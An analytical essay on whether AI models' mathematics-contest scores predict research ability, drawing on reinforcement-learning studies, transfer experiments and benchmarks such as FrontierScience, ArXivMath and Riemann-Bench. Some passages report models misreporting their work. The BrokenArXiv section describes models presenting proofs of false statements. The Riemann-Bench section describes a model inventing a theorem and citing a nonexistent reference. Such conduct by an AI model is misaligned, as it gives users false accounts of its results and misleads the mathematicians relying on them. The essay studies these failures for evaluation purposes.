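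Contest scores are bad at distinguishing a system that can only recombine known methods from one that can do more. For example, two hypothetical systems might enter a contest in which 95 percent of the problems can be solved with methods well covered in the training data. System A solves 95 percent of those problems and 5 percent of the others, while System B solves 93 percent and 40 percent, respectively. Both score about 90 percent. In a research field where only 30 percent of problems can be solved with well-covered methods, A would solve 32 percent of all problems and B would solve 56 percent.

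If training data coverage matters this much, the delay between contest success and research success should also vary by field. It should be short where open problems resemble many published ones, and longer where the necessary methods are new or unrecorded. A short delay in one well-documented branch of mathematics would then be a poor guide to the delay in biology, or even in another branch of mathematics.

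## Whether training on contest problems builds ability that transfers

In the experiment by Spiesberger and colleagues, practice on half of a test raised scores on the other half but did little for related tests. If contest training works the same way, a company could train a model to win gold at the IMO without making it any better at research. Whether contest success predicts research ability in the causal sense therefore depends on whether training on contest problems transfers to research.

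Most published experiments on training with contest problems use small models, with about 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The leading companies train much larger models for much longer, so the results below are only a rough guide to how contest training affects those models.

### How a model learns from an automatic check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on its own attempts at problems, without showing it how to solve them. The model writes several attempts at each problem, often eight, and a program checks them. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.

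A common version of the algorithm, called GRPO, compares each attempt's score with the average score for the same problem. Suppose a correct attempt scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and two of eight attempts are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a weight of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.7, and each wrong one gets about −0.6. If all eight attempts fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has only an 8 percent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, so it seldom learns from problems that are far too hard for it.

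Contest problems suit this method because they are clearly stated and the answer is often a single number or expression (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025, *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*). Proofs are harder to reward. In the AMO-Bench problem about 2,024 numbers, a model could find the right total without showing that no smaller total is possible, and a program that compares answers would still reward it. Checking proofs in Lean avoids this. According to *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), AlphaProof trained on roughly 80 million formal statements that a program had translated from problems in ordinary language. But Lean can check a proof only if somebody has already written the necessary definitions in Lean.

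Proofs that aren't written in Lean have to be checked by people, who can disagree about a proof even when they agree about the mathematics. In February 2026, Google DeepMind tried its research system Aletheia on the First Proof questions. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung et al., 2026) reports that five of seven experts accepted the system's solution to Problem 8, while the other two found it incomplete. None of the seven said it contained an error, but they differed over how much detail a publishable proof needs. Anyone designing an automatic reward for such proofs would have to decide in advance how much detail to require.

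Some research can be scored reliably by a program. AlphaEvolve and an earlier Google system, FunSearch, use a program to measure how good each candidate solution is. Ju and Dong (2026), in *AI for Mathematics*, note that such systems need a well-defined score and are not designed to develop concepts that connect different areas of mathematics. A similar method could therefore train models for some kinds of research, but probably not for the kind that Wolf and Abouzaid value most.

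### Measuring what a model can reach

To find out whether training teaches a model anything new, researchers need to know what the model could do before training. A single attempt is a poor guide because a model may be able to solve a problem but do so rarely. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

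Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers collect n attempts, count the c correct ones, and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong. With ten attempts, two of them correct, pass@1 is 20 percent. For k = 3 there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 56 of these contain no correct one, so pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53 percent.

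Training can make a model more reliable on some problems but able to solve fewer overall, which raises pass@1 and lowers pass@k for large k. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model solves one problem 30 percent of the time and another 2 percent of the time. After training, it solves the first 90 percent of the time and never solves the second. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 percent, but average pass@256 falls from almost 100 percent to 50.

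### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models, which had not yet undergone reinforcement learning, with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems that include pictures. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts.

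In one training run, the model's success rate on the training problems with a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling. On the 2024 AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

Lucky guesses might explain some of the base models' success. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. Of the seven that the base model solved, one was unclear, and five of the other six had at least one attempt that reached the answer by sound reasoning. The base models also overtook the trained ones at programming, where a lucky guess is unlikely to pass all the tests.

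Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ways of reasoning. In contrast, a small model trained by distillation, which meant imitating the written solutions of the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, beat its base model however many attempts each was given. The small model learned new ways of reasoning from R1, but R1 had itself been trained partly by reinforcement learning, and the comparison does not show whether R1 got them from that training or from its own base model.

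Even if the conclusion is right, the training could matter a great deal for research. A mathematician who needs an hour to check a proof would need more than six working weeks to check 256 of them. A model that gives a correct proof half the time is therefore much more useful to that mathematician than a model that gives one correct proof in 256. The difference in usefulness is much smaller when Lean can check the proofs.

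### Whether longer or better-aimed training adds anything new

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would change the result. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the reasoning boundaries of large language models. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites it for the claim that reinforcement learning helps most on tasks where the base model struggles at first. The *OMEGA* experiments showed no such general pattern, and the gains varied from task to task.

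Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a fall in pass@256 does not mean the model has learned nothing new, because larger losses elsewhere can hide new solutions. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1/8. At that rate, the chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 700 trillion. Further training on the problem can barely raise the chance of solving it within 256 attempts, but it still pushes the model towards the approaches it already uses most.

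Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the MATH problems and tested it on two harder sets. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training problems, the average share of test problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number of others.

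Chance could account for some of the newly solvable problems, since a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts has a 60 percent chance of failing all 256 attempts. Chance is a harder explanation to support for a second experiment, in which Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, using a version of the algorithm that penalises failures outright. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder tests. Because no attempt had succeeded, the training could only discourage wrong approaches, which seems to have made the model more likely to try right ones.

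With Chen and colleagues' full method, pass@256 on the 2025 AIME rose from 53.3 to 63.3 percent, or three more problems out of 30, but it rose by no more than 0.4 points on the other three test sets. They also attribute part of the improvement from short training runs to models learning to present answers in the form the checker expects. Their results weaken the claim that reinforcement learning never adds anything, but they do not show that it adds much.

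*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the losses from training to problems that the base model solves only occasionally. During training, the model may settle on a common wrong approach before it finds a rare correct one. This tendency is a problem for research, where the obvious approaches have often failed already and the one that works may be unusual.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests how training could let a model solve problems that were practically impossible for it, just by making it more reliable at familiar kinds of steps. If a solution has 40 steps and the model gets each one right 70 percent of the time, it would need about 1.6 million attempts, on average, to complete the solution. If training raises the rate for each step to 95 percent, about one attempt in eight succeeds.

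Training can go further with help from a stronger model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned. Both pass@1 and pass@256 improved for models from three families. However, the new ideas probably came from the teacher, as in distillation, and there is no teacher for a problem that nobody has solved.

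*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of this research, calls the success of reinforcement learning "highly contingent". Reinforcement learning may produce new behaviour near the edge of what the base model can do, and elsewhere mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. That seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far. Which problems lie at that edge also depends on the model's size, so a leading model might gain new abilities on problems from which a 7-billion-parameter model would learn nothing.

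### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan and colleagues tested whether mathematical training helps with other tasks. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer. Others learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating worked solutions written by a larger Qwen model. The table gives percentage scores for the base model, the supervised copy that did best at mathematics, and the copy trained by reinforcement learning.

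| Test | Base model | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medical questions) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
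| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

Both copies improved greatly at mathematics, but the supervised copy became worse at programming and following instructions. The copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on every test in the table. Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 existing models and found the same contrast between the two methods. Their measurements suggest that reinforcement learning damaged fewer of the model's other abilities because it changed the model's internal workings and choice of words much less than supervised training did.

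The transfer index is the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. For reasoning tasks outside mathematics, the copy trained by reinforcement learning scores 79.6, but without one test, ACPBench, it would score about 15. The base model started at only 10.7 percent on ACPBench, so the relative gain there was very large. Both training methods raised the ACPBench score by more than 50 points, so the base model may have been bad at giving its answers in the required form.

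The experiment also compares two ways of training on mathematics, but it would need to compare mathematics with another subject to test whether mathematics itself causes the transfer. Reinforcement learning on law questions or logic puzzles might have helped just as much. The results are good evidence that the training method affects transfer, but weaker evidence that the mathematics was responsible. None of the tests involved research, and the clearest gain, in programming, came from transfer between two kinds of contest problem.

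### Harder problems, combined skills and new approaches

OMEGA tests skills closer to those that matter in research. Sun and colleagues wrote programs that generate mathematics problems of particular types, so they knew exactly which method they had trained a model on. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 problems at a time, then tested three kinds of generalisation.

In the easiest test, the new problems needed the same method on a larger scale. A model that had practised counting the rectangles in an eight-sided figure might have to count them in a twelve-sided one. Training usually helped, but the benefit faded as the problems got harder. On one type of logic puzzle, the base model scored 30 percent, and training added 61 points on puzzles like those it had practised and 53 on harder ones. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, accuracy at the fifth difficulty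 level stayed at 3 percent after training on the first four.

Combining skills was harder. Sun and colleagues trained models separately on two skills, such as finding common divisors of whole numbers and finding the roots of polynomials, and then set problems that needed both, such as finding the common divisor of two polynomials. The models often became good at each skill alone, but on the combined problems they mostly gained about 6 points or less, and nothing in the polynomial example. The best pair of skills gained 15 points, so training can help with combinations when the skills are closely related.

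The hardest test required a different method for a familiar kind of problem. For example, a model might practise counting the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The natural method is to add up the cases with three, two and one c, which gives 40 + 60 + 30 = 130 words. The model is then tested on counting the words of length n that can be made from n − 1 copies each of three letters. Going through cases becomes impractical as n grows. A better method is to start with the 3ⁿ words that an unlimited supply of letters would allow and subtract the only three that are ruled out, those that repeat a single letter n times, which leaves 3ⁿ − 3.

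After training, accuracy on problems of this kind stayed near zero in most of the seven settings. One setting improved by 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some of its easier problems. In another, about the rank of a matrix, training lowered accuracy on the test problems from 70 percent to 40 percent, apparently because it made the model stick to a method that no longer suited them.

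These results give reason to doubt that contest training teaches a model to find new methods. Even the hardest OMEGA problems have short solutions that people already know, so solving them would still be far from inventing a method new to mathematics. But the training in these experiments used only 1,000 problems of one or two types. A leading model's training is far larger and more varied, which may make it more likely to learn when to change its approach. Sun and colleagues suggest that models may need to see many different strategies earlier in training.

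### From contest models to research systems

OpenAI has published too little about its general-purpose methods for outsiders to tell how much training on contest problems contributed to its 2025 gold-medal result or to the later model that disproved the unit distance conjecture.

Google DeepMind has said more about how it built Aletheia. Feng and colleagues attribute the system's abilities to an advanced version of the Deep Think model that won Olympiad gold, more computation while it works on a problem, and tools that help it navigate the literature.

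Aletheia works in a loop, according to a Google DeepMind diagram. A generator writes a candidate solution in ordinary language, and a verifier checks it. If the verifier finds no fault, Aletheia returns the solution. If the solution needs only small repairs, a reviser makes them and the verifier checks it again. If there is a critical flaw, the generator starts over. Aletheia can also report that it found no solution.

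A separate verifier may help because models do not always check their own work well. Sun and colleagues found that for about 38 percent of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to the easiest OMEGA problems, the model had first reached the right answer and then changed it.

Feng, Jung and colleagues ran two versions of Aletheia, built on different Gemini models, on the ten First Proof questions. Both gave candidate solutions to the same six questions and none to the other four. The team chose this restraint because it considers reliability the main obstacle to wider use and suspects that many mathematicians would accept fewer solutions in return for greater accuracy. The verifier was still far from perfect. One version gave a solution to Problem 7 that experts found critically flawed, even though a further automatic check had examined and revised it.

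The other version solved Problem 7, using more than ten times as much computation as any problem the team had tried before. The generator took much longer to find a candidate solution, and the verifier returned solutions for revision more often. A system that had learned only to write good Olympiad solutions in one attempt would probably not have solved it.

### Contest training, scale and search

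AI systems' progress from contests to research could have come from contest training, from larger or better base models, or from search, meaning the extra attempts, checks and revisions a system makes while working on a problem. In contests, the evidence is clearest for search. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes a procedure in which models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 checked and refined their own solutions. The procedure solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, far more than the same models solved without it. Because it did not retrain the models, it must have drawn on abilities they already had.

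More search does not always help. On one family of OMEGA problems, allowing leading models from early 2025 up to 32 attempts raised their scores at moderate difficulty, but they still scored zero at the highest difficulty.

The published comparisons on research are much less clear. Feng, Jung and colleagues say that Aletheia had improved since December 2025, but both its base model and the procedure around it had changed, so the improvement could have come from either or both. Of the two versions they ran in February, the one with the newer base model solved four questions and the other solved five if Problem 8 counts as correct, a difference that could easily be chance. People can also replace some of the search. Two researchers sampled outputs from the public Deep Think model, combined the best ones, and solved Problem 10 with far less computation than Aletheia used.

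There may be no single correct share of the gain to assign to each factor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system solves 2 percent of research questions with neither contest training nor search, 6 percent with contest training alone, 5 percent with search alone, and 30 percent with both. Contest training adds 4 percentage points without search and 25 with it. Most of the gain in this example depends on having both, which is plausible because a search succeeds only if some attempts are good and the verifier can recognise them.

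A proper test would compare eight versions of a system, one for each combination of three choices: contest training or equally long training on something else, a small or a large base model, and search or a single attempt. All eight would try the same new research questions. Small laboratories could run a reduced version, but only a few companies could run the test with a leading model. Neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published such a comparison.

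## Contest scores and research-benchmark scores compared

Anyone with a set of scores can check whether the models that do best in contests also do best on research questions, while an experiment on causes needs a company's cooperation. Such a comparison tests only the ranking sense of "predict". Most of these comparisons use research benchmarks, whose questions have known answers.

### One benchmark with two tracks

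OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) introduced FrontierScience, a benchmark that tests the same models on both contest problems and research tasks. It covers physics, chemistry and biology, so its contest problems resemble those of the science Olympiads, not the mathematical Olympiad.

The Olympiad track has 100 questions, written by 42 former medallists and national coaches. Each question has a short answer, such as a number, a formula or the name of a process. One physics question asks for a point where a third mass would stay in balance in a rotating system of two masses.

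The Research track has 60 tasks from 45 scientists. According to *FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), each represents at least three to five hours of a scientist's work on part of a research project. The answer is a long written analysis, which GPT-5 marks against a ten-point list of requirements called a rubric. In a task about a family of dyes, for example, an answer earns one point for explaining how the size of a positive ion affects which of two products forms. An answer passes if it earns at least seven points, and a model's score is the percentage of its answers that pass.

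The pass mark makes the two tracks hard to compare directly. A model that earned six points on every task would score zero, while one that earned ten points on a quarter of the tasks and nothing on the rest would score 25 percent. A model with a low Research score may therefore have produced a lot of partly correct work.

The scores below come mainly from The Decoder's article *GPT-5.2 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, and some decimals come from Dataconomy.

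| Model | Olympiad | Research | Olympiad rank | Research rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 25.2% | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.1% | 12.4% | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 17.5% | 3 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 66.2% | 15.9% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 12% | under 1% | 5 | 5 |

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score almost the same on the Olympiad questions, but GPT-5.2 passes twice as many research tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4 both score lower than Gemini on the Olympiad track but higher on the Research track. Gemini's Research score is the least reliable figure in the table because it comes from a secondary report by AI CERTs. Dataconomy lists GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok as the leading models on that track and omits Gemini, which is consistent with a score below 15.9 percent.

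Newer models did not always score higher either. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 both scored 25 percent on the research tasks, while GPT-5.1, released between them, scored about 19 percent.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. With only 60 research tasks, the standard error of a score near 15 percent can be almost 5 percentage points, so the order of Grok and Gemini could easily change with a different set of tasks. The 13-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is harder to explain by chance, but Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting than the other models. At its lowest setting, GPT-5.2 scored 67.5 percent on the Olympiad questions and 18 percent on the research tasks, close to Claude and Grok. OpenAI's staff also discarded questions that the company's internal models could answer, which probably lowered the scores of OpenAI's models relative to the rest.

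### What happens without the weakest model

The correlation between the two tracks is 0.87 across all five models but 0.33 without GPT-4o, so it supports ranking systems by contest scores less strongly than the first figure suggests. Removing GPT-4o also lowers the rank correlation from 0.7 to 0.4, which a random ordering of four models would match or exceed three times in eight.

This is range restriction, the weakening of a correlation when only cases with similar scores are compared. GPT-4o, an older model, scores far below the others on both tracks, so including it mostly shows that reasoning models outscore a model without reasoning training. The other four models' Olympiad scores are within 11 points of one another, and in a range that narrow, differences in style, settings and luck matter as much as differences in ability.

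A standard formula predicts how far a correlation should fall from range restriction alone:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation in the full group, and u is the spread of scores in the narrower group divided by the spread in the full group. The standard deviation of the Olympiad scores is 27.5 points with GPT-4o and 5.0 without it, so u is 0.18. The formula then gives a correlation of 0.31, close to the 0.33 in the data. A strong overall relationship between contest and research scores would produce about this weak a correlation among models this similar, so the weak correlation is not evidence that the relationship fails among the leading models. However, five models are too few to establish that a strong overall relationship exists.

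For someone choosing between two leading models, however, the low figure is the relevant one. A gap of one or five points on the Olympiad track is very weak evidence of which model will do better on the research tasks.

Later scores show a similar mismatch. Wizwand's *Scientific research reasoning on FrontierScience Research* (2026), a leaderboard that collects scores from other sources, ranked ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Pro first in May 2026 with 33.4 percent, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 23.3 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 20 percent. *ScienceArena* (2026), which covers science Olympiad papers, shows Gemini 3.1 Pro and a newer Gemini model with the best results across 13 tests, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7, a later model than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 led on the four papers from 2026. The gap of about three points between Claude and Gemini on the research tasks could be chance, but this is the second generation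 in which Google's model has trailed Anthropic's on those tasks despite strong Olympiad results.

The leaderboard also mixes single models with teams of AI agents. Argus, a small model, scored 13.2 percent alone and 25 percent when several copies worked in parallel. That difference is bigger than the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's report on another such system, separates runs with a minimal set-up from team runs because a team can use more computation.

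### Seven models on contest and research mathematics

The best evidence on how models rank comes from MathArena, which now tests them on research questions as well as contest problems. For ArXivMath, one of the research tests, a language model reads the abstracts of new mathematics papers and writes questions with a definite answer, such as a number or a formula. Automatic checks then remove questions that are unclear or that follow from earlier work, and a member of the team reviews the rest. The 103 questions come from papers posted between January and April 2026.

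BrokenArXiv tests whether a model will claim to prove false statements. MathArena's team makes each of the 87 statements by changing a true one from a new paper, perhaps by reversing the direction of an implication, then asks the model to prove it. The model passes if it responds that the statement is false or that it cannot prove it, and fails if it presents a proof.

*Beyond Benchmarks* gives the scores of seven models on these tests and on the 2026 USAMO.

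| Model | USAMO 2026 | ArXivMath | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 60.7% | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 51.2% | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 44.6% | 45.0% | 9.2% |

The models rank in nearly the same order in every column. The rank correlation between the USAMO and each research test is 0.96, and a random ordering would have a 1 in 720 chance of agreeing at least that closely. The ordinary correlation between the USAMO and ArXivMath is 0.89. It does not depend on the weakest model, Step 3.5 Flash, and rises to 0.94 when that model is excluded. The USAMO scores are widely spread, so range restriction has much less effect here than it did on FrontierScience.

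These results have weaknesses too. The USAMO has only six problems, and MathArena's team warns that contests this short are not reliable for comparing models. The seven models are also a selection from a longer list. Even so, the results are what people who rank systems by contest scores would hope to see.

Models with similar contest rankings can differ greatly in reliability. Contest scores do not directly measure how often a model claims to prove false statements. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 3 points on the USAMO and by 34 on BrokenArXiv. A mathematician who chose GPT-5.4 because its contest score was almost as high would get a model that claimed to prove most of the false statements it was given. Claude Opus 4.6 earned nearly half the marks on a national Olympiad but claimed to prove more than 95 percent of the false statements.

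A model that always declined to prove anything would score 100 percent on BrokenArXiv, so a high score alone doesn't show mathematical ability. GPT-5.5's result is impressive because the same model also had the highest score on ArXivMath, where declining earns nothing.

### Near-perfect contest scores beside very low research scores

The data company Surge AI reported a much less encouraging result in April 2026 in *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark consists of 25 private problems from mathematics professors, graduate students and IMO medallists with doctorates. The problems came from the contributors' own research and routinely took them weeks to solve. Two other experts had to solve each problem from scratch before it was included. The models could use search and write programs, and each tried every problem 100 times.

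Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 6 percent. Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 scored 4 percent, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 3 percent, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2 percent. Garre and colleagues note that these models or close relatives of them scored near-perfectly on the AIME and reached gold level on IMO problems. They take the contrast as evidence that contest mathematics and research mathematics differ qualitatively.

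One failure supports that reading. The problem was to count the algebraic objects that satisfy three conditions, which would take an expert an estimated 40 to 50 hours. The model replaced the theory named in the question with an unrelated one, invented a theorem to support the switch, and cited a nonexistent reference for it. It then used the theorem to calculate an answer of 2²⁹⁹. Olympiad problems need so little specialised theory that a model has few chances to make this kind of mistake.

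The low scores alone are weaker evidence. A problem that a model always solved would be worth 4 percent, so the gap between first and last place amounts to one problem out of 25. Scores this close to zero, like scores close to 100, are a poor basis for ranking models.

Benchmarks described as "research-level" also vary widely in difficulty. ArXivMath and Riemann-Bench both take their questions from recent mathematical research, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66 percent on ArXivMath and 6 percent on Riemann-Bench, even though it had tools only for Riemann-Bench. A contest score cannot correspond to a single level of research performance when the same model's scores on two research benchmarks differ by a factor of ten.

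### One general factor behind many benchmarks

A model can score near 100 percent in contests and near zero on research problems even if both depend on the same ability. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models and benchmarks on one scale, and MathArena uses a related method to estimate the scores of models on tests they have not taken. In a simple version,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

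where C is the model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a measures how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. The method works because one number per model accounts for much of the variation between benchmark scores. Psychologists call such a number a general factor when they find it in people's test results.

Suppose, with invented values, that a is 1, a contest has difficulty 0 and a research benchmark has difficulty 6.

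| Capability | Contest score | Research-benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 4 | 98% | 12% |
| 5 | 99% | 27% |
| 9 | over 99.9% | 95% |

The first row resembles the contrast that Garre and colleagues found, even though research in this example requires only more of the same ability that contests require. Reversals in the order of models are better evidence of separate abilities, because if both tasks depended on a single ability, a model that is better at contests should also be better at research, apart from chance. Gemini's position on FrontierScience is such a reversal, while Riemann-Bench's low scores could also arise from a single ability.

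In MathArena's results for the seven models, one factor accounts for 89 percent of the variation in four tests: the three in the table and a group of contests that ask only for a final answer. That figure makes the evidence for a single factor look stronger than it is, because all four tests are mathematical and chance alone would produce a fairly large first factor among so few models.

The common factor is weaker between more distant subjects. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared 34 models on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and GPQA, the graduate-level science test. The correlation was 0.72, so each score accounts for about half of the variation in the other. For a model that scores 80 percent on the software test, the fitted line gives 87 percent on GPQA, but the 95 percent prediction interval runs from 71 percent to above 100. Google's models tended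 to do better on GPQA than their software scores implied, and Anthropic's tended to do worse, so developers' priorities evidently affect scores in ways that a single number per model does not capture.

A general factor explains why a contest can rank models roughly in order of research ability even if research uses none of the contest's tricks. But if the science and software tests measure the same factor, they could rank models about as well, and a contest score would add little for someone who already knew the other scores. None of the comparisons above tests whether, among models with equal general scores, those with higher contest scores do better research. That test would be needed to show that contests measure something particular to research.

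### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5 to 97.6 percent

Scores on the hardest level of Epoch AI's FrontierMath, Tier 4, have risen as in the last row of that invented table. FrontierMath is a collection of problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. At Tier 4's launch in July 2025, the month of the Olympiad golds, the best model scored about 5 percent, according to the Chinese technology site QbitAI. A Google research system later reached 48 percent, a result that Garre and colleagues cite. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6 percent for the model of the same name.

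The first and last figures come from different versions of the test. The original had 50 problems, and the corrected version, which Epoch AI published in June 2026, has 43. It was part of a revision that dealt with errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. If 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, a perfect solver would have scored only 58 percent, and a score of 5 percent would have been about 9 percent of the highest possible score. Corrections can therefore explain only a small part of the rise.

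This supports the claim that contest success comes first. Anyone who concluded from the gold medals and the 5 percent score in July 2025 that research-level problems were out of reach would have been wrong within 14 months. The scores on Riemann-Bench could become outdated just as quickly, and every model that Garre and colleagues tested is already well behind the leaders. However, Tier 4 is only one case of research-level success following contest success, in one subject.

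Tier 4 also used to separate models that the Olympiad no longer could. Claude Opus 5 got full marks on the 2026 IMO but scored 73.2 percent on Tier 4. Claude Fable 5, which lost a mark on the stick-cutting problem, scored 87.8 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0 percent. With GPT-6 Astra so close to the maximum, Tier 4 is now nearly as uninformative about the best models as the Olympiad.

A model that does well on Tier 4 does not always do equally well on other tests. In OpenAI's own table, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert-level questions, while three Claude models scored 63.6 to 65.0 percent. Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, have the same score on Tier 4, but on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests scientific work on a computer, Fable 5 scored 21.4 percent and Fable 5.1 52.6 percent.

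AI systems are further behind in materials science. On *FrontierMat*, an October 2026 benchmark of research problems in the field, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 47.3 percent and the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 47.6 percent. Extra training on materials science raised a small Qwen model's score from 36.7 to 55.4 percent, about level with GPT-6 Astra. Research-benchmark scores, like contest scores, can therefore reflect targeted training as well as general ability.

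### Questions that come with answers

Research benchmarks are closer to research than contests are because they require specialised knowledge and longer arguments. But like contests, they give the system a question whose answer someone already knows.

ArXivMath makes its questions from research papers. Suppose two mathematicians wonder how many links a certain kind of network can have, suspect after some months that the maximum has a simple formula, and prove it. The benchmark's question would be "What is the maximum number of links?" The question reveals which quantity is worth studying and that a neat answer exists. The model can calculate a few small cases, guess the formula and get full credit without a proof, whereas in research that guess would be only a conjecture.

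The chemistry example in FrontierScience gives away even more, because its prompt names the part of the dye molecule that chemists have learned to modify and calls the modification a significant advance. The model has to explain the method and its effects. The rubric awards points for the explanations that the scientist who wrote it expected, so a model might lose marks for a better idea that nobody had thought of. OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark does not test whether models can generate novel hypotheses or work with real experiments. Wang and colleagues did not measure how well scientists do on the tasks, so nobody knows what score a competent researcher would get.

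Garre and colleagues admit the same about Riemann-Bench, whose problems all have known solutions. They say the most ambitious research also requires new conjectures and frameworks.

Unlike contest problems, the statements in BrokenArXiv are not guaranteed to be true. SOOHAK's faulty questions are similar. Both benchmarks test whether a model checks the problem itself, which contests don't test, although the testers still know where each fault is.

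Other benchmarks are meant to cover more of the research process. AstaBench, from the research institute Ai2 (2026), is a set of tests for AI research assistants. The best agent scored about 53 percent overall in the first results. Agents did reasonably well on separate tasks such as searching the literature and running code, but much less well at carrying a research idea through from start to finish. Choosing an idea also requires some sense of what is likely to work. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared six models on predictions about science and found that skill at reasoning was not a reliable guide to skill at forecasting.

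Contest scores and research-benchmark scores may agree partly because the tests share a format. A model that is good at finding short, checkable answers to fixed questions will do well on both the AIME and ArXivMath. FrontierMath now has a separate set of open problems that nobody had solved when Epoch AI collected them, but the model still works on questions that someone else chose.

A contest can correlate strongly with a research benchmark but only weakly with research itself. The correlation between the USAMO and ArXivMath was 0.89. Suppose ArXivMath scores correlate at 0.7 with the quality of the models' actual research, a figure that nobody has measured. The correlation between the USAMO and actual research could then be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.95. It would be near the top of that range if models that do well on the USAMO also tend to have the research abilities that ArXivMath misses,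 and near the bottom if they tend to lack them.

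## How often AI systems solve open mathematical problems

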